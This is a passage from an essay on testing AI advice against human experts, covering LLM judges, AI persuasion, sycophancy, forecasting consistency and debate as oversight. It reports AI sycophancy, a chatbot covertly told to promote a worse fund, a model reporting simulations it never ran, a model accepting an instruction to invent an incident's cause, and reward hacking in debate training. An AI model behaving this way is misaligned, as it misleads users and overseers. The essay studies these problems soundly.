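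They argue that this agreement is misleading because the judge exaggerates the differences between models. The experts' average scores for the six models ran from 3.04 to 4.14, while DeepSeek's ran from 2.72 to 4.54. This exaggeration matters to anyone who wants to know how much better one adviser is than another. But it can't explain the agreement by itself, because tau depends only on the order of the answers, which spreading out the scores doesn't change.

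A more likely explanation is that the LLM judge is more consistent. Each expert's grade reflects partly what experts in general think of an answer and partly that expert's own taste or mood. If two experts' grades correlate at *r*, a judge that captured all of what they share and nothing else would correlate with each of them at √*r*. For EuroExec's average scores, *r* was 0.29, so such a judge would correlate with each expert at about 0.54. A consistent judge can agree with each expert better than the experts agree with one another, for much the same reason that Meehl's formulas beat clinicians.

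An LLM judge can be consistent and still be wrong, because it applies the same odd preferences to every question. When several experts grade the advice, their individual odd preferences cancel out.

The Harvard study suggests that LLM judges may exaggerate the advantage of AI writing. GPT-5.5 never preferred the human reviewers' work in 132 comparisons. If it had sided with them as often as the three editors did, it would have preferred their reviews about 18 times. Using a judge from a different company should reduce models' known tendency to favour their own writing, but Claude and GPT-5.5 may judge reviews by similar standards. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites research finding that language models reviewing papers rate those written by language models above those written by people.

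Labels can also influence LLM judges. In another study cited there, they preferred answers labelled as human or expert to answers labelled as AI, and never mentioned the label in their explanations. So an LLM judge that favours AI writing when answers are unlabelled can favour the answers labelled as human when labels are added.

The published comparison with DeepSeek covers only answers by models, so it doesn't show whether an LLM judge would have noticed that the human answers were better, which was the experts' clearest finding. Anyone who wants to use an LLM judge to compare AI with human advisers needs to test this.

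### Can AI explain a new law?

When Romanian politicians propose a law, an official memorandum sets out the reasons for it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six language models the changes in 15 proposed laws and asked each to write the most likely memorandum, five times per law. An LLM judge, the only grader in the study, then rated how close the results were to the official text, from 1 to 5.

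Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored about 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did best on laws that carry out European Union directives, which follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on laws with particular political motives, such as one that set aside money for a religious institution. For these laws, they gave plausible reasons that weren't the official ones. Haiku usually found the right kinds of argument but was less reliable on details and sometimes invented article numbers or dates. A busy legislator could easily miss these errors in an otherwise competent text.

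The scores themselves are not very reliable. The judge never gave less than 3, and in 97% of cases it gave one model exactly 4 for its coverage of the arguments. Longer texts tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.56. The three best models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters on average and the others about 3,000, so it is hard to tell how much of their lead came from better arguments and how much from more arguments. In EuroExec, where people did the grading, length made almost no difference to the scores.

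No official took part as a grader or a competitor, so the study doesn't compare AI with human policy advice. It also rewards something other than good advice, because a memorandum defends a decision already made and may leave out the real motives. A model that said the law was a bad idea would have scored poorly, even if it was right. In a blind comparison, officials would read two memos written before the decision, one by their own staff and one by an AI, and say which they would rather have had.

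### Why do the results conflict?

The studies with human competitors differed in ways that could easily decide who won:

| Study | Tasks | Position of the people | Source of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroExec | Only those a small model had failed | Answering their own question about a case they knew | The same people |
| DASH-3 | Chosen to fall outside people's usual training | One hour, under deliberate stress | The Air Force |
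| Harvard | Papers that academics had submitted for comments | Paid specialists, reading in their own field | The review service |

Time pressure and unfamiliar problems probably account for much of the AI's lead in DASH-3, but they can't explain the Harvard result, because the reviewers there worked in their own fields and had good reasons to do well.

The type of task may explain more. A paper contains most of what a reviewer needs, and an AI reads the last table as carefully as the first page. Its training also covers something about almost every method and topic. An executive's question leaves out a lot, and the adviser has to work out what is missing. EuroExec's graders gave the models their lowest marks for reasoning and relatively high ones for communication, which fits this explanation, although the models' marks for different qualities mostly rose and fell together.

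The grading criteria matter at least as much. Both studies rewarded complete answers, but they defined completeness differently. The Harvard judges looked for comments in broad areas such as methods, theory and framing, which favors an AI that covers everything. EuroExec's checklists listed specific points. The models couldn't see these checklists, so broad coverage earned them little, while the experts who wrote them knew what was on them. On the five general qualities, where neither side had this advantage, Fable 5 scored within 0.3 points of the experts.

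Neither kind of grading shows whether the advice was right. The venture tournament measured judgment by how much money each project raised, but EuroExec has no such check. The first item on the grocery chain's checklist requires only a clear recommendation, with reasons for rejecting the other options, and none of the eight items specifies which option is best. Memos for and against 300 Italian shops could both meet every item.

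## Can people recognise advice that is better than their own?

People who grade advice often compare it with what they would have recommended themselves. This works while the grader knows more than the adviser. Once the adviser is better, the grader marks down the answers on which the adviser is right and the grader is wrong.

### A perfect adviser who scores 80%

Suppose an official is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and grades advice on them by whether she agrees with it. An adviser who is right about all 100 disagrees with her on the 20 she gets wrong and scores 80%, while an adviser who copies her opinions scores 100%.

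Grading by agreement doesn't always go this wrong. If the adviser's mistakes have nothing to do with the grader's, the score to expect is

score = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *g*),

where *a* is the chance that the adviser is right and *g* the chance that the grader is. The second term is there because two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question agree with each other. With *g* at 80%, an adviser who is right 70% of the time scores 62%, and one who is right 90% of the time scores 74%. The better adviser still wins, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

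The main problem is advisers who share the grader's mistakes. A language model is trained on much of what the experts have read, so it may make many of the same mistakes.

As with averaged estimates, adding graders helps only with mistakes they don't share. If three officials are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote can't correct a habit that a whole profession shares, and EuroExec's graders may have shared such a habit.

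### Talking people round

A good adviser can try to change the grader's mind, and AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, paid participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person arguing for the proposal, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

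| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The human side had several advantages. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

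AI's lead seems to come from supplying more information faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. The restriction changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims. But across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

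The total number of claims a partner made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could also barely tell when a partner was making things up. Their suspicions correlated at only 0.05 with the share of claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

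None of this is evidence that AI gives better advice. The researchers decided which side each persuader would argue, and the same skill would have worked for the opposite side. In Gans's formula from earlier, persuasion raises *r*, the chance that the client follows the advice, but doesn't change *a*, the chance that the advice is right. Suppose a minister is right 60% of the time on her own, and a more persuasive adviser raises *r* from 20% to 80%. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, her accuracy rises from 63% to 72%. If the adviser is right 50% of the time, her accuracy falls from 58% to 52%.

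### The worse of two funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested persuasion on a choice with a right answer, which policy opinions rarely have. Investors decided how much of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

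For someone who invests 45 units, the first provider leaves 43 × 0.91, or 39.1, and the second leaves 39 × 0.97, or 37.8. Both amounts then grow at the same rate, so the first provider is better for this investor whatever the market does. For someone who invests all 100 units, the second is better because it leaves 91.2 units rather than 89.2.

The investors could ask a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked this model which of the two providers was better, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, though, they told it to promote one of them, chosen at random, without telling the investors. Other investors got advice from people who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider.

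| Adviser | Correct choices when promoting the better fund | Correct choices when promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary people | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly. The professionals' results come from only 200 investors. When the professionals promoted the worse fund, they did about as well as the chatbots, and any difference could be due to chance.

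Disclosure made no clear difference. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. But they didn't know which fund would earn it, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased. A warning that named the fund might have worked better. Herweg argues in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that openness about the use of AI isn't enough, and that the system's built-in objectives and the economic interests behind it are what matter.

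Being good at the task gave limited protection. Among investors who had put in 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. (Some of the 88% may just have picked the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them.)

However, the payment rules imply that choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, so few people had a reason to do the arithmetic. Someone choosing a pension might be more careful, although real fees are also harder to compare.

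### High ratings for advice that changed nothing

If people can't always tell good advice from bad, their satisfaction with an adviser is also weak evidence that the advice is good. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

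People rated the AI as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since the results are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10.

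The human advisers were untrained and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525, so the ratings aren't surprising. More than a third of the people they advised doubted that their adviser was human, though the main results were the same among those who didn't.

When they named an amount, the AI and human advisers recommended similar sums, about £36 on average. But when the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the £97, it gave all of it to charity, 20 times out of 20. In conversation, the AI seems to have adapted to the user. It affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. The more people felt that an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was.

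Nobody can say how much these people should have given, so we can't tell from this experiment whose advice was better. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers instructed the AI to raise donations, and it did. In this one it had no such instruction, and it mostly helped people do what they had already planned.

### Telling managers what they want to hear

This tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking is called sycophancy. Earlier research traces it largely to training. Companies train language models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their views. The training therefore favours the copy over the perfect adviser.

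Managers' requests for a plan often contain a mistake. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu planted three such mistakes in business cases and gave the cases to four models (*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, March 2026).

| Instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" of a global product | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
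| Move half of all bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales | Objected, then complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invent the cause of a major incident to meet a deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The table is a poor guide to which company's AI to trust, because it covers only 12 answers, one per model for each instruction, and newer models have come out. The second instruction isn't strictly impossible, contrary to the researchers' claim, because the company could find new bottle customers. GPT-5.1 tried to rework the goal into something achievable, which may have been decent advice.

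The first row is the most worrying for anyone who wants strategic advice. GPT-5.1 and Gemini refused to help with a lie, but both accepted a target of 100 users for a global product. If a manager had set that target in good faith, either model would have provided a plan without warning them about the target.

Another part of the study suggests why such a plan might look fine. Gemini made recommendations in 30 business cases, before and after management experts had cleared up ambiguities in the instructions. An LLM judge gave it 3.15 out of 5 for respecting the manager's constraints with the original instructions and 4.53 with the clearer ones. Its score for how practical the recommendation seemed hardly changed, so Gemini's advice sounded ready to carry out even when it had guessed what the manager meant.

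Sixteen working managers also graded ten decisions. They gave an average of 4.58 out of 5, while the LLM judge gave 3.53. The average correlation between two managers' scores was only 0.16, partly because nearly all their marks were high and so varied little. This also means that their marks did little to distinguish better advice from worse.

Users can make the problem worse by looking for agreement. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports that, in an investment experiment with 374 people, chatbots strengthened people's tendency to seek confirmation.

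### When is checking easier than finding?

People can often recognise an answer that they couldn't have found. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 by hand might have to try two dozen primes, but anyone can check in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Many mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find, and so is some advice. A health minister may never have thought of paying a vaccine manufacturer to keep a production line ready, but once an adviser suggests it, she can ring the manufacturer and ask for a price.

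Suppose the perfect adviser in the example of the official and the 100 decisions now gives reasons, and the official can verify them in a share *c* of the 20 cases she would have got wrong. She changes her mind in those cases, so the perfect adviser scores 80 + 20*c*. The copy still gives her old answers, so its score falls to 100 − 20*c*. The perfect adviser scores higher than the copy if she can verify its reasons in more than half of the 20 cases.

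The calculation assumes that bad arguments never convince her, which the index-fund experiment suggests is optimistic. On balance, the neutral chatbot's good advice corrected about 65% of the investors who would otherwise have chosen wrongly, and its bad advice misled about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen rightly. Good advice was only somewhat more persuasive than bad advice, even though two short sums would have settled the question. A second adviser arguing for the other fund might have pointed out those sums.

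Knowing what to look for also helps. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people with experience of evaluating language models used checklists to compare pairs of answers. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with checklists written by people, but only 61% of the time with checklists written by Gemini, when guessing would give about 50%. The test covered only 100 pairs, but it is a reason not to let an AI both give the advice and decide how to judge it.

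*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short mathematics problems, computer code and logic puzzles among the tasks that allow cheap, reliable checks. Open-ended answers often have neither a single correct version nor a rule for checking them. A memo to a minister usually mixes the two kinds:

| What the adviser tells the minister | Can she check it? |
|---|---|
| Your real goal is fewer deaths, whichever virus comes | Yes, she knows her own goals |
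| The contract lets the manufacturer raise the price next year | Yes, by reading the clause |
| The manufacturer would keep a production line ready for less | Mostly, by asking for an offer |
| The chance of a pandemic is 6%, not 3% | Not from the memo |
| If you buy, neighbouring countries will buy too | Not before she decides |
| There is no better option | Only by searching for one herself |

Advisers can therefore prove their worth most easily by pointing to something specific, such as an error, a contradiction or an option that nobody had considered. Verifying that a plan has no serious flaw is much harder, because the minister would have to check everything. A long, fluent memo can mislead her if she takes its length as a sign that someone has already done that.

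Forecasts are the hardest part of advice to check by reading. One adviser can give excellent reasons for a forecast of 6%, and another can give equally good reasons for 3%. The minister could compare how well each has forecast other events, but that requires a record of scored forecasts, which good arguments can't replace.

Sometimes she doesn't need to know who is right. In the earlier medicine example, the production line was the best option across a wide range of probabilities. So if she trusted the other figures, she could see that it was better than her own plan even if she couldn't forecast the epidemic herself.

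## How could advice be tested before its results are known?

A minister who has six weeks to decide can't wait five years to find out whether her adviser's forecast was right. Researchers have tried or proposed several quicker tests, though each measures something slightly different from good advice. Researchers can look for contradictions in the advice, have a second adviser attack it, ask other judges to rate it, or try the adviser on old decisions.

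### Answers that have to fit together

The easiest test is to check whether an adviser's probabilities are consistent with each other, which can be done before any outcomes are known. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that there is a 60% chance that a flu strain will reach the country this winter, a 50% chance that hospitals will run out of beds if it does, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The chance of both must equal the product of the first two, which is 30%, so the minister can tell before winter starts that at least one of the three answers is wrong.

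Anyone who could bet with the adviser at these odds could make a sure profit of 10 cents. For 40 cents, they would sell the adviser a ticket that pays one euro if the strain arrives and the beds run out. For 30 cents, they would buy a ticket that pays 50 cents if the strain arrives. They would also bet 50 cents at even odds that the beds will run out, with the stake returned if the strain doesn't arrive.

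In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used guaranteed profits like this one to measure how badly a forecaster contradicts itself. They wrote ten checks and counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. It failed the conditional check from the flu example 41% of the time on questions from forecasting sites and 66% of the time on questions based on news articles.

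Newer models still contradict themselves, but how often depends on whether related questions are asked in the same conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, nearly every model broke nearly every consistency rule in more than half of the cases. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. A model can make its later answers fit the earlier ones when they are in the same conversation. A tester should therefore use separate conversations, while a ministry that wants usable numbers should ask the related questions in one.

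The same checks can be used on human advisers, who would fail some of them too. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), when people give probabilities for three or more possibilities that cover every case, the total tends to be more than 100%.

### Can a consistent adviser still be wrong?

An adviser can put the chance of a pandemic at 3%, keep every related answer consistent with that figure, and still be wrong because the true chance is 6%. An adviser who answers 50% to every question will pass several of the checks.

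Even so, contradictions give some indication of accuracy. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that did worse on the conditional check also tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The check on opposites was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's answers to remove one kind of contradiction, neither its accuracy nor its results on the other checks reliably improved.

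Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They used a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches. For each question, another model wrote several related ones, and the forecaster answered them all separately. A small model, trained for the purpose, then read all the answers and the reasons behind them and produced new probabilities. The researchers compared this with simpler methods on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026:

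| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | 83–86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Adjusting the numbers until they fit | −2.8% | 100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | 100% |

The last method removed every contradiction and made the forecasts less accurate. When the trained model wasn't given the forecaster's reasons, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that a contradiction is most useful as a sign of a mistake in the reasoning. If an adviser's three flu figures contradict each other, the minister should ask how the adviser got them before changing any.

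A tester can also check how an adviser responds to new evidence. Filbry and colleagues gave models a series of experimental results and compared their updated probabilities with the correct ones. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points below the ideal calculation's. Models that could reason first did much better. On a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run, but it did well once it could run code.

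Recommendations can also be checked for consistency. Paleka and colleagues suggest looking for circular preferences. For example, an adviser might prefer the full vaccine stockpile to half of it, half of it to a reserved production line, and the production line to the full stockpile. Advice to buy vaccines when the chance of a pandemic is 4% but not when it is 6%, all else equal, would be another clear failure. These checks can expose a bad adviser, but they can't show that an AI's advice is better than an expert's.

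### Two AIs and a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with people recruited online and several language models as judges. The questions were about ten technologies that few people know well. By design, about half the human judges started with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. For comparison, other judges heard a single AI argue for one answer, right or wrong, and could question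 it.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human judges' gain is encouraging, but they finished only 7.6 points above random guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way, so that lead could be luck. The nine-point gap between the two human groups' final scores could also be luck. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma got clearly worse, while Claude's decline could be chance.

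Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of several human judges, giving more weight to the confident ones. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. A ministry that used debates might therefore do better to have several officials vote separately than to have them discuss it in a meeting.

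*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler format on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judges' score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

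The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges mostly summarised the critic's objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, and a busy minister could also summarise objections without checking them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, so she could get most of the benefit by having a second adviser write a one-page critique of the first adviser's memo.

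Companies can also use debate to train models. A model trained to score well with an AI judge normally learns, gradually, to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems while a second copy criticised its solutions. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers based the reward on the true answers.

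But in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 50 to 150 words, which were sometimes too few to explain a problem properly. Much of the advantage of the AI persuaders described earlier also came from how much they wrote.

### Does debate work when nobody knows the answer?

These experiments don't show that it does. Each one used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure how often the judges were right. Elasky and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that their result extends to subjects where answers are harder to check. Carro and colleagues call their task simple because its difficulty came from unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

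Debate will probably help most with the parts of advice that the minister can check for herself, such as a clause in the vaccine contract. When the advisers disagree about a forecast, she may side with the better speaker.

Two copies of the same model may also share a false assumption, and then neither will challenge it. If the organisers assign one side to argue for buying the vaccine and the other to argue against it, neither side has a reason to mention the reserved production line.

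### Asking a future judge

Ozzie Gooen, whose case for "AI intellectuals" came up earlier, has suggested having a better judge evaluate the advice later. An AI or a person would recommend a strategy today, and in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator available would give it a numerical score. Forecasting systems would predict that score now, giving the client an immediate estimate of the advice's quality. Gooen also mentions waiting until an AI can be trusted to do the scoring, instead of setting a date.

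A judge in 2036 might have the manufacturer's internal documents, figures from countries that bought the vaccine and countries that didn't, and a better understanding of how flu spreads. It could also estimate what would have happened if the minister had chosen differently, though it still couldn't observe this. It would need clear instructions to judge the advice by what the adviser could have known at the time, or outcome bias would return.

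The obvious objection is that the method is circular, because it relies on one AI to judge whether we should trust another's advice. An evaluator trained on the adviser's writing, or built by the same company, may share the adviser's mistakes and therefore rate bad advice highly.

Another problem is that forecasts of the evaluator's scores may predict the quality of the advice less well than they predict the scores. Suppose the forecasts correlate at 0.7 with the scores, and the scores correlate at 0.8 with the true quality of the advice. If the forecasts are related to quality only through the scores, they correlate with quality at 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, which would still be useful. But the forecasters may do well mainly by guessing the evaluator's biases. If the evaluator gives higher scores to long memos with many headings, forecasters can predict those scores quite accurately without knowing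 which advice is good.

People can reduce the circularity without removing it. They could test the evaluator on decisions where a randomised trial has already shown which option was better, without giving it the result. They could require evaluators from several companies to agree, and have human specialists check a random sample of the scores. The client should also write down today what would count as a trustworthy evaluator. Otherwise, people in 2036 could choose an evaluator because it rates their own past decisions highly.

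A one-year test of Gooen's idea would be easy to run, though nobody can have completed a ten-year test yet. Advisers would record their advice now, and forecasters would predict the scores it will get from next year's best model. A year later, that model would score the advice.

### Predicting what another panel will say

Reciprocal scoring, a method from Ezra Karger and colleagues, doesn't require waiting for results. It rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. For example, a ministry could ask two separate panels how many people would die in a pandemic if the ministry had no vaccine in stock. Each forecaster's score would depend on how close they came to the other panel's median answer.

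If you believe that the other panel is skilled and trying to get the answer right, your best guess about its forecast is usually your best guess about the truth. The method can therefore reward careful work on questions whose answers will never be known, such as what would have happened if a different option had been chosen. Gooen's forecasters also predict someone else's judgement, but that judgement comes from a future evaluator that should know more than anyone does today.

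Suppose an AI is scored on how closely its forecast matches a human panel's. If it has good reasons to put the chance of a pandemic at 6% but correctly expects the panel to say 3%, it gets the best score by saying 3%. A perfect imitator of the experts would therefore get full marks, and an AI that was better than them would have to hide it to do as well. Two panels scored against each other can also make the same error without either losing points.

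One partial solution is to show the panel the AI's evidence and ask the AI to predict what the panel will say after a week of checking it. If the evidence is good and the panel can recognise that, the AI no longer has to leave it out of its prediction. But this still depends on whether people can recognise advice that is better than their own.

### Advice for 1976

In 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu that had appeared at an army base, but no pandemic came. Researchers could give the officials' files to an AI trained only on text from before that decision, then compare its advice with the real advisers' and with what happened. With enough old decisions, they could test 10- or 20-year forecasts in an afternoon.

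Past decisions aren't a fair test of today's models, because the models were trained on text that reports the results. Telling them to ignore the results doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier scores, which measure forecast error, between models told to ignore what had happened and models without that information.

Later knowledge can also leak in through a search tool, a document with the wrong date, or the wording of a question written by a researcher who knows the outcome. Suppose an AI adviser would be right about 60 of 100 old decisions. If leaks reveal the answers to ten of the 100, its expected score rises to 64, since it would have got about six of those ten right anyway. Those four extra points could be mistaken for a real lead over human experts.

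Leaks that look rare can affect many questions. In the AIA Forecaster study mentioned earlier, 1.65% of search results contained later information. If a system reads 50 results for each question and the leaks are spread evenly, about 56% of the questions will include at least one. (In practice leaks probably cluster, so the share would be lower.)

Metaculus and other critics distrust backtests, which use questions whose answers are already known, as proof that AI matches the best forecasters. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues announced a "superhuman" forecaster with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). But they had statistically corrected only the AI's forecasts, and without that correction the AI scored 0.0999. Danny Halawi could not reproduce the result on different questions.

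A model trained only on old text would avoid some of these leaks, provided its builders removed modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated pages. But modern models learn from much more text than survives from before 1976, so the historical model would probably be weaker than today's systems. If it gave bad advice, that would be little evidence that today's systems do too. Good advice would be stronger evidence about today's systems, but still indirect because it came from a different model.

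A more modest version tests a model on events from the months after its training data ends. Yuan and colleagues did this and limited the news search to articles from before each question's release. The date filter can still make mistakes, and the test covers only short-term results. Paleka and colleagues add that some new kinds of question have no suitable past cases. Before 2020, for example, there were few cases for testing a forecaster on pandemics like COVID-19.

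Even if a past decision's outcome is kept perfectly secret from an adviser, nobody knows the results of the options that weren't taken. The swine flu decision is an exception, because no pandemic came. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. If a historical model recommended the air strike, nobody could know how the strike would have ended. If it recommended the blockade, it would have agreed with a decision that turned out well, but a different choice might have worked too. Old decisions are therefore better for testing an adviser's forecasts than its recommendations.

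### A trial with real decisions

Each of these methods covers part of the problem, and a trial could combine them. The trial would need decisions that are important enough to justify expert advice, common enough to provide an adequate sample, and quick enough to show results within a year.

Suppose 40 regional health authorities each contribute 25 decisions, such as where to open vaccination clinics, whether to order extra flu vaccine, or which hospital wards to expand before winter. If the AI and the experts disagree about a fifth of these 1,000 decisions, the authorities will have 200 disagreements to randomise, slightly more than the earlier calculation requires for an AI that is right in 60% of such cases. Decisions by the same authority tend to resemble one another, so a careful trial would collect more.

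The trial would work like this:

1. **Equal conditions.** The AI and a team of three or four specialists get the same file and up to two days. Either side can ask the authority's staff to make up to ten phone calls, and gets only the answers to its own questions. This keeps the search for information in the test, whereas the Kickstarter tournament left it out.
2. **Sealed advice.** Both sides record a recommendation, the options they rejected, and their forecasts for each main option. The AI company can't change its model until the trial ends.
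3. **A chance to refuse.** An editor puts both recommendations into the same short format and removes clues about who wrote them. The authority can reject a dangerous or illegal plan, but only before it knows which one it would have to follow. The trial reports all such refusals by side, since an adviser that often proposes unacceptable plans should not look better for it.
4. **A coin toss.** Where the remaining recommendations differ, chance decides which one the authority follows. The researchers compare results by the advice assigned, even if a manager later abandons the plan. Otherwise, managers could improve one side's record by dropping its least popular ideas.
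5. **Early indicators.** Before the first decision, each authority says what it will measure, when, and how much each result is worth.

For a vaccination campaign, the early indicators might be the share of people over 65 vaccinated by December, the number of wasted doses and the cost. Figures for hospital admissions would follow in March. Suppose the authority values each avoided admission at 5,000 euros and counts each wasted dose as a loss of 10 euros. If two plans otherwise cost the same, one that avoids 20 more admissions but wastes 3,000 more doses is better by 70,000 euros.

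An early indicator can be misleading. For example, a campaign could raise the vaccination rate by reaching healthy people who live near a clinic, while the frailest people stay at home. The organisers should check whether the December figures predicted the March figures in past campaigns, and keep collecting later results after they publish the early ones.

The coin toss also makes the forecasts more useful, because conditional and causal forecasts are the same when chance picks the option. Nobody can replay a real decision as researchers did in Freeciv, but over 100 or more cases the trial would show whether an adviser tends to exaggerate what its plans will achieve.

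The other methods would have smaller roles. Evaluators would check both sides' answers for consistency before anyone knew the results. For a random half of the decisions, a critic could challenge each recommendation before its author finalized it, which would show whether criticism leads to better outcomes. Some of the human teams could also use AI, so that the AI alone was compared with the strongest opponent on the ladder. Each extra comparison would require more decisions.

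For decisions too large for a coin toss, such as wars and the vaccine stockpile, both sides could still seal their advice and forecasts, and separate panels could estimate what would have happened under the rejected option. Gooen's future evaluator could open the file in 2036 and score it. Its verdict would be much weaker evidence than the results on clinics and wards, but those results wouldn't show that the same AI gives good advice about wars.

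The trial would also need fresh decisions for each new model, because that model's training data may include news reports of how the first 1,000 decisions turned out.

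## How soon could AI advice surpass the best experts, and what could hold it back?

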